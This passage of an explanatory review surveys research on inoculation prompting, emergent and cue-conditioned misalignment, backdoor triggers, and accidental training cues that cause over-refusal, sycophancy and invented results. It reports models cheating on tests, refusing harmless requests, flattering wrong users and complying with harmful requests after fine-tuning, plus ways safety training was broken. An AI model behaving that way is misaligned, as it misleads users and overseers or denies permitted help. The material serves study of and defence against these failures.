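Tan and colleagues then tested data that cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. One data set contained insecure code, another contained answers that exploit how they are graded, and a third expressed odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A single instruction describing the model as malicious and evil greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. The models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described general malice rather than that specific behaviour.

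In the backdoored data, where a trigger accompanied the insecure code, the instruction had to mention a trigger but didn't have to name the right one. Telling the model that it behaved unusually after some unusual token made the trigger largely ineffective, so a curator could use this defence without knowing the trigger or finding the poisoned examples. Instructions that described evil behaviour but no trigger worked much less well.

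Wichers and colleagues tested four more kinds of data. For each, they tried many instructions and measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted trait before fine-tuning and how well it inoculated against the trait during fine-tuning.

| Training data | Unwanted trait | Model | Correlation between the two measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the test shown | Cheating on tests | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
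| Restaurant reviews whose scores depend on ambience | Scoring by ambience | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.90 |
| Maths answers that praise a user who is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Gemma, 2 billion | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | Abuse | Qwen 2, 7 billion | 0.69 |

Because of these correlations, the curator can choose an instruction by testing candidates on the original model, without any training. But this method can miss good candidates. On the coding data, none of the instructions made the Qwen 2 base model cheat before fine-tuning. Yet with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, even though every training solution was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the untuned model couldn't follow instructions well enough to show their effect. *Inoculation Adapters*, a 2026 paper that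 replaces the prompt with removable weights, found that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to produce any, possibly because the model refused.

The restaurant-review test is the closest to the film-review example. Each prompt listed the topics of the review, which made the link between ambience and high scores easier to learn. The best inoculation prompts stated the pattern precisely. Instructions that attributed the higher scores to food or shoe size worked much worse, so mentioning just any false pattern was not enough. Inoculation also helped in a second version, where the scores depended on whether the review mentioned food and the prompts didn't list topics.

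Small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the maths setting, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it were. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning malice prevented misalignment better than prompts that only mentioned evil. Longer training may weaken the protection. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this with the code and the Reddit replies, and suspect that training eventually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction.

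Inoculating data that didn't contain the unwanted trait didn't significantly harm the wanted skill in any of the four settings. But on harmless Reddit replies, it made the model worse at following instructions in general.

### Less to learn, or a new cue

In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Wichers and colleagues say the method works because the instruction leaves little for training to change. Tan and colleagues likewise suggest that inoculation makes the data less surprising to the model.

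The instruction may also act as a cue, so that the model learns the trait but shows it mainly when the instruction is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this *conditionalization*. It would apply to any fixed prompt, whatever its meaning, and to wanted and unwanted traits alike.

A formula that Wichers and colleagues propose can accommodate both explanations:

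change in a trait without the prompt = k × (level in the training answers − level the prompt already produces)

The second factor is what remains to be learned. The factor k is the share of the learned change that persists without the prompt. It ranges from 0, where the change appears only with the prompt, to 1, where the change is just as strong without it.

Suppose the training answers have both traits at a level of 100, and the model starts with neither. An inoculation prompt raises the unwanted trait to 80 before training and doesn't affect the wanted one. The table gives the levels after training, without the prompt.

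| Training prompt | Unwanted trait, k = 1 | Wanted trait, k = 1 | Unwanted trait, k = 0.5 | Wanted trait, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to either trait | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Asks for the unwanted trait | 20 | 100 | 10 | 50 |

The two-weight model may explain what determines k. One weight acts on every input, and the other acts only when the training prompt is present. If the two features have the same scale, training divides the change equally between them, and k is 0.5. If the prompt's feature is four times as large, k falls to 1/17. A conspicuous prompt could therefore confine nearly everything a fine-tuned model learns to inputs that include that prompt.

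Wichers and colleagues estimated k by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two traits, such as playfulness and brevity, and measuring eight traits with and without the training instruction. Across 32 comparisons, k was close to 1, which means the prompt hardly acted as a cue in that experiment, though k was somewhat lower where the effects were large.

In the same experiment, inoculating playful, brief answers against brevity worked well, but inoculating empathetic, playful answers against playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy. The instruction to be playful had already made the model's answers more empathetic, which left less empathy to learn.

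Tan and colleagues also found evidence that a prompt's meaning matters. When models were trained on insecure code, neither a meaningless token nor a placebo prompt prevented misalignment, even though the placebo closely resembled a working prompt and lacked only the mention of errors in the code. In another experiment, they taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then used the names as inoculation prompts. Telling the model that it was Bob inoculated against Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish directly. A name has no such effect before the model learns the association, so the prompt must work through what the model already connects with it. However, the name Alice had a much weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers don't explain why.

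Riché and Warncke repeated and extended seven set-ups from the two October papers, mostly with smaller models, and got different results. In five of the seven, an irrelevant fixed prompt, such as a fact about Venus, partly or completely suppressed at least one trait. It had no such effect on the Spanish answers in capitals, and the coding test was inconclusive. Real inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait too, which matches the prediction in the table for a k below 1.

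Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with many rewordings of it, so that no exact phrase could serve as a cue. The wanted trait usually recovered, but in most set-ups the unwanted one did too. Part of the benefit of inoculation must therefore come from the change of prompt between training and use, though they could not determine how much. They still think that inoculation affects the unwanted trait more than the wanted one when it works well. Many of their results come from a single training run, so the differences between set-ups are uncertain.

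The two explanations are compatible. A prompt that asks for the trait leaves the model less of it to learn, and the model may tie some of what it does learn to the prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that best brought back an inoculated trait also put the model into an internal state resembling the one it was in during training. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The finding is a correlation, from two behaviours in two sizes of one model family, and doesn't prove that the internal state causes the trait to return.

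### Misalignment that needs a cue

If a trait is tied to a cue, tests without the cue will miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for such traits after three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and changing the training prompts. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and had another model judge 100 answers to each. They then repeated the test with prompts that resembled the harmful training data.

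In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. The harmful recipes were all for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while none of the safe recipes included fish. After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. However, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question about money mentioned the maritime industry, 8.7% when a bored user was on a fishing trip, and 1.4% when the question concerned a seafood dinner. These questions didn't ask for recipes, so the model had associated bad behaviour in general with fish and the sea.

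The next experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string. The conversations contained no such request, so training on them put little pressure on the model to unlearn a link between code and bad behaviour.

| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
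| 20% insecure code, 80% conversation | GPT-4o | Answer formatted as code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversation | GPT-4.1 | Answer formatted as code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversation | GPT-4o | Answer formatted as code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversation | GPT-4.1 | Answer formatted as code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | GPT-4o | Answer formatted as code | 0.1% | 0.41% |
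| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A teaching purpose | Near zero | 7.1% |

Even 10% harmless conversation in the training data almost eliminated misalignment on the ordinary questions, but it reduced misalignment much less on questions with the cue. With the cue, the average rate of misalignment rose with the share of insecure code, though on some questions it peaked at an intermediate mixture. Dubiński and colleagues trained additional models at several mixtures to check that this pattern was not due to chance.

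Training on the conversations after the insecure code worked far better than mixing them in. The remaining 0.41% is only about ten answers in 2,400, though they were concentrated on two of the eight questions. The paper emphasises that later training did not eliminate the conditional misalignment, but the comparison with the mixtures is at least as informative for a developer, because it suggests that the order of the data matters a lot.

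The last row of the table covers the security-course version of the insecure code, which had seemed to leave models well behaved. When Dubiński and colleagues mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose in the test questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers, while models trained on secure code did not. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

#### Cues left by inoculation

Dubiński and colleagues then inoculated GPT-4.1 against misalignment from insecure code with the instruction that described the model as malicious and evil. The trained model also gave misaligned answers under innocent system prompts, including one that described it as a truthful assistant. A high rate of misalignment under the training instruction itself would prove little, since that instruction openly asks for malice. The innocent prompts did not bring out misaligned answers from the original model or from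 one trained on secure code. Across the prompts the researchers tried, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%.

A second test used 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting instruction, among 3,000 harmless examples. Models trained without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time when they were given this instruction and asked their name. The researchers inoculated ten models with a system prompt during training that told them to adopt an unexpected character when playing a role. When tested without that prompt, seven of the ten said "Hitler" in at most 1% of answers.

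With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was nearly 100%, far higher than without inoculation. Instructions *never* to adopt an unexpected character, or to be funny when playing a role, could also bring the persona back. Results varied widely between training runs, and under the instruction to be funny, some models never gave the name while others gave it 90% of the time. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The wording of the inoculation prompt therefore affects both how well it suppresses the trait and how wide a range of prompts can bring the trait back.

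### The model's own answers

In these experiments, the models learned from answers that people or other models had written. Much reinforcement learning is instead *on-policy*, meaning that a model learns from answers it has just produced. An inoculation prompt should leave a weaker cue in on-policy training, because answers the model wrote under the prompt already match how it behaves under that prompt and leave it little to learn.

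Dubiński and colleagues tested this with confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful, helpful answers to everything else. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers it had written under this prompt, and on answers from Qwen3-32B. To leave the model something to learn from its own answers, they discarded every answer containing a word that began with the letter "a".

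With the inoculation prompt restored, 11.6% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned after training on the model's own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. The prompt had asked for good behaviour outside trivia, so obedience to it can't explain either figure. Prompts that resembled or contradicted the inoculation prompt produced no misaligned answers after training on the model's own answers. The benefit was large for DeepSeek-V3.1 but absent for Qwen3-32B.

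Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from another model's answers without reasoning, 18.4% of its own answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned. The rate was 3.1% when the training data contained the reasoning behind each wrong answer. That reasoning typically included a remark that the user wanted a wrong answer, so it may have worked as an extended inoculation prompt. This explanation is incomplete, because the rate was only 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the empty markers around it.

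#### Use at Anthropic

Anthropic's production training has both of these advantages. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and had become more generally misaligned. They told the model during training that this cheating was acceptable. The model wrote its answers and learned from them under the same prompt, with written reasoning throughout. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues stated that Anthropic had begun to use inoculation in training Claude. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe its use for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

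MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation on finished transcripts, rewriting the prompts to permit cheating and fine-tuning a model on the result. This did not prevent misalignment, especially in tests where the model acted as an agent. The failure supports the view that inoculation works better when the model writes its answers with the inoculation prompt already in place.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest a further reason why inoculation prompts succeeded in production. People associate evil less strongly with cheating on a programming test than with a Nazi persona, and a model may have learned the same association from human writing. If so, an inoculation prompt has a weaker association to break. The team's own results roughly fit this explanation, but the experiments differed in many other ways.

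The reduction of 75% to 90% comes from tests without the training prompt, so it doesn't show how a production model behaves when something in its input resembles that prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also cites Wong and colleagues (2026), who found that inoculation only partially protects against cheating itself in reinforcement learning.

### Showing the model where the trait does not belong

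Ordinary inoculation puts the same prompt on every example, so no example shows the model what to do without it. A model could fit all the examples and still learn that the wanted trait also depends on the prompt, or that any similar prompt calls for the unwanted trait. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add the missing cases in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, using a method they call *stratified inoculation prompting*.

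The curator first finds a small set of examples that clearly lack the unwanted trait. All other examples receive the inoculation prompt. The clean examples receive varied prompts that don't ask for the trait. For answers in French and in capitals, where the curator wants only the French, these include:

- a request to be supportive;
- an unrelated fact about snow leopards;
- an instruction to write in lower case;
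- an instruction to disregard the inoculation prompt.

The first two examples teach the model to use French under ordinary prompts. The last two show it that not every prompt about capital letters calls for capitals.

Clean examples may be rare, so the program repeats them. In an earlier version of the work, Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe a training run of 5,000 examples, of which 3,750 had both traits. The other 1,250 were 250 distinct clean examples, each used about five times.

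They tested the method on six pairs of traits, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In every case, when prompts didn't ask for the unwanted trait, models trained with this method showed it less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation. This also held for kinds of prompt not included in the training. On average, the models kept more of the wanted trait too. Training entirely on clean data produced even less of the unwanted trait across the full range of prompts, but it needed 20 times as many distinct clean examples.

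Repeating clean examples could also improve ordinary inoculation, so the researchers ran a control that repeated the same examples equally often and put the inoculation prompt on all of them. The stratified version did better than this control on both traits, so the varied prompts themselves contributed. A simpler form of selective inoculation, with one standard assistant prompt on all the clean examples, helped on average. But when the unwanted trait was a poetic style, the trait was more common under other prompts than with ordinary inoculation.

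The curator doesn't need to sort the data perfectly, but mistaking a flawed example for a clean one teaches the model to show the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts. The trait became more common as these mistakes increased. Adding the inoculation prompt to a clean example did little harm, so it is safer to treat every doubtful example as flawed.

Mistakenly putting the inoculation prompt on clean answers is harmless and can even be useful, because those answers are counterexamples to the link between the prompt and the trait. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the flawed answers under the prompt with clean ones, the prompt produced the trait less often, roughly in proportion to the share replaced. They also tied the trait to a password, which acts as a backdoor. A company that planted such a backdoor could keep it closed by removing the password from users' messages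 before they reach the model.

All these tests used supervised fine-tuning on two known traits, with clean and flawed versions of the same answers. Real data may contain several flaws, including ones that a curator can't recognise or describe in a prompt.

#### Repairing the model afterwards

Gautam and Shah use consistency training to remove the cue after inoculation. They collect about 200 answers that the inoculated model gives without the inoculation prompt, then put the prompt in front of the same questions and train the model to give the same answers. This teaches the model to ignore the prompt and requires no clean data from elsewhere.

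Three models with 8 or 32 billion parameters, all inoculated against dangerous advice on extreme sports, gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. After consistency training, the rate was close to zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions and answers reduced misalignment only partly, so the benefit didn't come from extra training alone.

Gautam and Shah also tried 17 other prompts. On the sports data, paraphrases and indirect hints produced at most 3% misaligned answers. On medical and financial advice, no prompt produced more than 4%, except for a general instruction to be malicious. This is good evidence that the repair extends beyond the exact wording of the inoculation prompt. An untested cue might still trigger misalignment, though, and Dubiński and colleagues found triggers that shared only a few words with the original prompt.

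### Sycophancy

A model may stop showing an unwanted trait and still not do what the curator wanted. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, is an example. In Wichers and colleagues' maths data, users proposed correct solutions, and the model praised them and confirmed the result. Most prompts describing the user as correct made the model agree less often with wrong solutions after training. Prompts that asked for praise reduced only the praise, and the model still accepted wrong answers.

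*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) examined what models did when they stopped agreeing. It used a rebuilt version of this maths task and tried 16 inoculation prompts, each placed before or after the user's message, with four training runs for each combination. Placing the prompt after the message worked better, reducing agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average. The best prompt reduced it by 55.3 points.

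Yet the models actually corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of answers under every condition. They refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided a clear position, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's wrong result. A test that counted only agreement would have shown a large improvement. Also, unlike in the restaurant reviews, how strongly a prompt brought out sycophancy before training only weakly predicted its effect.

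A likely reason is that the training data in the original task contained no corrections, because the user was always right. Inoculation can make agreement less common, but it doesn't supply examples of a model finding the user's mistake and working out the right answer.

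## Accidental cues in released language models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew which cue or trait to look for because they had put it into the data. The data behind a released assistant also contain patterns that nobody chose, left by the many separate data sets that developers combine. Murray and colleagues call it *chunky post-training* when a model learns these patterns. Post-training is everything that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and the chunks are the separate data sets.

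They distinguish this from ordinary shortcut learning, where every input has a well-defined right answer. Assistant data contain examples where a behaviour should occur, but few similar cases where it should not. A set of refusals, for example, may contain no harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

### An automated search for failures

Developers usually discover such failures only after release, when many people use the model in many ways. Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), to find them earlier. The user describes a kind of failure, such as contradicting people who are right. The tool only needs to send prompts to the model and read the answers:

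1. The program draws up to five descriptions of prompts from a large pool, such as "is in Russian" or "is about cars".
2. A language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. One round typically produces 360 prompts.
3. The tested model answers, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Scores above 70 are meant for clear failures.
4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far. In the next round, it favours the descriptions that occur in them.

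Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel, because each search settles on different kinds of prompt, and kept 75 results for each model and type of failure. The table shows what percentage of those 75 were failures. All the models except Tülu 3 were leading products of late 2025.

| Type of failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
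|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Ignoring distress or other needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Needless code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Needless maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

Sonnet 4.5 once refused to help with an ordinary programming task involving invoices and vouchers, calling it dangerous. In another case, Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

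The percentages measure how well the search worked, not how often the models fail in use. With typical settings, the 15 searches try between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts and keep the 75 worst results, so a model could score 100% while failing on fewer than 0.3% of the prompts tried. A low score is also hard to interpret. Murray and colleagues say the models may handle maths more reliably than the other behaviours, or the search may be worse at finding maths failures. Comparisons between companies are uncertain too, because the pool of descriptions came from Tülu 3's training data and the judge was Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models being tested.

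However, the failures generally persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. They tested 20 rewordings of each of the top 45 prompts from a search, sampling 100 answers to each version. Except in the maths search, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, only slightly lower than with the original wording.

Most of these tests used no system prompt. When the researchers added the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce but did not disappear. Someone using a chat app with such a prompt would probably see fewer failures than a programmer who sends questions without one.

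A cue can also be reliable but hard to name. Haiku 4.5 denied that 5+8=13, and it gave the same kind of answer to most small sums. It answered no in all 20 attempts when asked whether it was *correct* that 2+5=7, but never when asked whether it was *true*. Murray and colleagues tried dozens of versions of the question and found no clear pattern in grammar or layout.

### From a failure back to the training data

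The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made Tülu 3 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 published all the data it used, including about 940,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the causes of Tülu 3's failures can be studied more closely. Murray and colleagues' second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), searches these examples for the source of a failure.

TURF uses a language model to describe each training prompt in ten short phrases and each answer in ten more, then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. When the researchers give it a failure, one judge model describes the faulty answer without knowing what was wrong with it, and a second picks the descriptions most responsible for the problem. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data and counts how many of their prompts belong to each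 group. The suspected cue is the feature of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

#### Formal words and code

Tülu 3 sometimes answered a question about language with code if the question used elaborate vocabulary. TURF's count for formal, elaborate wording was 831 out of 1,000.

That count shows how common formal wording is among training examples with a lot of code. It doesn't show how well formal wording predicts code, because it leaves out formal prompts whose answers contain no code. The method also doesn't adjust for group size, so a feature that is common everywhere could get a high count. A word search gives better evidence here. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these uses are in a single coding data set.

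#### Who made which model

Tülu 3 sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models, such as Claude. Murray and colleagues trace this to about 220 examples describing Tülu 3's identity, or 0.02% of the data. *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's report on the model, gives the number as 240, from 24 handwritten examples repeated ten times.

Two rules fit these examples: naming Ai2 when asked who made Tülu 3, and naming Ai2 when asked who made any AI model. Correct answers about other developers' models would contradict the second rule, but Ai2 may have removed them when it filtered out answers containing information about models or their developers.

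The number of identity examples is close to the 250 documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. However, the identity examples were meant to change the model's behaviour, and only the breadth of the change was accidental.

#### Mathematical notation and invented results

One maths collection makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, appears in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other maths collections. A maths prompt with LaTeX therefore almost certainly comes from this collection, where 65% of the answers use a Python program for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it may invent the program's output.

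To test the link, Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to maths problems from another source without changing the problems' meaning. Tülu 3's use of the algebra program rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong.

A similar test used the layout of data-extraction tasks, whose training answers are often a single word. The researchers put 1,500 logic questions in this layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often leaving out the reasoning, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, hardly changed, so it is unlikely that the layout simply made the questions harder.

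Some training examples were plainly bad. In several, a parent or other user asked an ordinary question and the answer was a short story. Tülu 3 gave literary answers to some simple questions about 8% of the time. Other examples had a sensible purpose but too narrow a subject. In a few, the response declined to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the model then refused various harmless questions about that phone.

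### Removing examples and adding balancing ones

Tracing a failure to similar examples establishes only a correlation. Murray and colleagues therefore retrained models on altered data for two of the patterns.

In the first, harmless case, Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to two-part maths problems with a remark that it hopes the answer is correct. Over 100,000 training examples have this two-part form, and 93% of them contain the remark. Models trained without the remark never produced it, so it didn't come from pretraining. When the researchers varied the numbers of two-part problems with and without the remark, the models used it more or less often. They had apparently learned roughly how likely the remark was rather than a fixed rule.

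The second pattern caused errors. About 11,000 prompts in the data teach Tülu 3 to push back when a user is wrong. Around 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as "When did James Watt invent the aeroplane?", and the answer denies the claim. Tülu 3 learned to also deny true claims phrased this way, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

Removing these examples or adding counterexamples (questions in the same form about true inventions, with correct answers) made false denials rarer. The effect of the counterexamples agrees with the experiments in which researchers controlled their share directly. In every condition, the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so they kept the skill that the examples were meant to teach.

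Removing the rest of the 11,000 prompts also lowered the general rate of denial. The error therefore depended partly on examples that didn't mention inventions, so a developer who inspected only the 250 would have missed part of the cause.

False denials were also less common when earlier exchanges came before the question, even if those exchanges were training examples in which the answer correctly denied a false claim. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the question form only as an opening message.

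### What later training changed

The retrained models went through supervised fine-tuning only, while the released Tülu 3 went on to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Ai2 published a version of the model from each stage, so Murray and colleagues could track three accidental habits across the stages, including very short answers in Malay and Indonesian.

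The habits generally persisted, though they sometimes became stronger and sometimes weaker, and the researchers couldn't find a rule that predicted which. Even the invented algebra results remained after reinforcement learning on maths problems, although that training rewards correct answers. The 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3 were all fine-tuned on the same examples, and all three had clearly learned the accidental patterns, though the smallest followed them most consistently.

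Preference training can also create new cues. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes one in OLMo 2, another open model from Ai2. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but often complied when they included an instruction about the answer's format.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, traced this to the preference data. It compared the direction in the model's internal activity from the old answers to the new ones with each preference pair's direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. In the pairs that matched best, the prompt was a harmful request, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused.

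Retraining without the 30,000 best-matching pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78% but slightly lowered maths performance. Swapped pairs also train the model to refuse, so the 78% doesn't measure the effect of the original pairs alone. Twenty language models had written the answers in the data, and leaving out those from the four worst reduced the behaviour by 84%. A model can therefore pick up a habit through the choice of models that generate its training data.

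An overall score can miss a narrow cue. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) studied a newer Ai2 collection of about 260,000 preference pairs. The researchers expected it to make models flatter users more, but general tests showed almost no change. Flattery had increased on one kind of prompt, nonsensical or pretentious questions about physics. Changing the training data or the training process only partly removed this effect. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), the accompanying paper, tested such corrections on traits deliberately planted in 5% of the data. All of them, including inoculation prompting, could reduce the traits substantially, but deleting the affected words was less reliable for broad traits.

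### Words tied to refusal and compliance

Safety data are especially prone to accidental cues because most answers are either refusals or ordinary help. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines VLGuard, a public data set for training models that answer questions about pictures. More than 80% of its harmless questions begin with the same question word, and only harmful requests begin with "share".

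After safety training on this data, LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, refused 4.5% of harmless questions in their original wording and 91.8% when the researchers reworded them to begin with "share". Without safety training, the model refused 0.4% of either version, so the new wording alone did not make the questions seem harmful.

The common question word had the opposite effect. The safety-trained model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of harmful requests as originally worded, and to 24.7% after one rewording that began with this word. Part of this increase may have another cause, since the rate for the model without safety training also rose, from 64% to 74%. But rewordings that didn't begin with the word remained ineffective against the safety-trained model. Blanking out either word also shifted the probability of refusal in the expected direction. A developer who tested only requests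 worded like the training data would have missed this weakness.

Chen and colleagues propose unlearning instead of training on refusals. One version scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful requests. After the same rewordings, the resulting model gave harmful answers to 5.1% of harmful requests and refused 7.6% of harmless questions. However, it seldom refused harmful requests outright and usually gave irrelevant answers, which may confuse people who don't know why.

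The cue can be longer than a single word. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part from requests in text-only safety data and kept the rest. For instance, a request for help with stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving documents legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After it was trained to refuse the harmful originals, it refused all of the harmless requests.

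Developers often add ordinary instructions and answers to prevent this. In Xue and colleagues' tests, about 22,000 such examples helped far less than 248 harmless requests made from the harmful ones.

| Llama 3 after safety training | With about 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refused school maths problems | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused harmless requests in a hard test (OrBench-H) | 99.9% | 59.2% |
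| Complied with harmful requests (SorryBench) | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples share harmless wording with the harmful requests, so they are counterexamples to the link between that wording and refusal. Most general examples don't contain the wording, so they don't weaken the link. Along with the improvement, the model complied with more harmful requests. The measurements are rough because the researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases.

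Other kinds of protective training can have similar effects. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports that several models trained to resist hidden instructions in documents refused harmless technical text containing security terms, though a version trained by Meta did not. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that formulaic openings in safety answers can also make models more sensitive to superficial cues, even when they don't contain a refusal.

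### Causes in closed models

The evidence from Tülu 3 and OLMo depends on open data. Researchers who have the training examples, the intermediate versions and the recipe can change one part and measure the effect, instead of inferring the cause from the finished model (Ai2, 2026). Murray and colleagues had no access to the training data for Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Tülu 3's denial of true inventions makes a similar cause plausible for Haiku's denial of correct sums, but nobody has published a test of this.

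OpenAI has traced one such habit in its own models, which mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often from GPT-5.1 onwards. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as without it. These figures describe ordinary use rather than the results of a search for failures.

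OpenAI then examined the reward it had used to train the personality. In 76.2% of the data sets it checked, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. Nobody had intended to reward the words, but they spread with the playful style, much as mentions of a year can spread if they happen to be common among rewarded answers.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the personality, but during training, goblin mentions grew by almost the same proportion without that prompt. In the fish-recipe experiment, by contrast, the misaligned answers appeared only on questions related to the cue. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI reused some of its models' answers as training data, so the words could have ended up in examples without the personality prompt.

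OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, so its account is less conclusive than the tests on altered Tülu 3 data. Its evidence is still much stronger than outsiders could gather, because it combines usage figures with a direct check of the reward. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although the personality was never available in GPT-5.5. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins.

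## Who can plant a feature when fine-tuning is hosted or the weights are open

OpenAI could suppress the goblins with an added instruction because it controls the prompts in its own products. It could not have done this for an open-weight model, since whoever runs a downloaded model decides what text goes into it. Who can plant a feature or defend against one depends on who controls the data, the training run and the prompts given to the deployed model.

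In a hosted fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of its model on them, and the customer sends queries to that copy without receiving the weights. With open weights, the publisher no longer controls the model after releasing it.

| | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Provider | Whoever published the weights |
| Training data | Customer, plus anything the provider adds | Whoever fine-tunes the model, and the makers of any public data they use |
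| Training run | Provider | Whoever fine-tunes the model |
| Prompts at use | Customer, plus anything the provider adds | Whoever runs the model |

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of access an attacker may have: adding examples to training data, changing weights directly, sharing a poisoned adapter, and uploading data to a hosted service. Uploading data gives the attacker the least control, but in 2023 researchers used OpenAI's own service to break the safety training of one of its models with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

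### A secret prompt added by the provider

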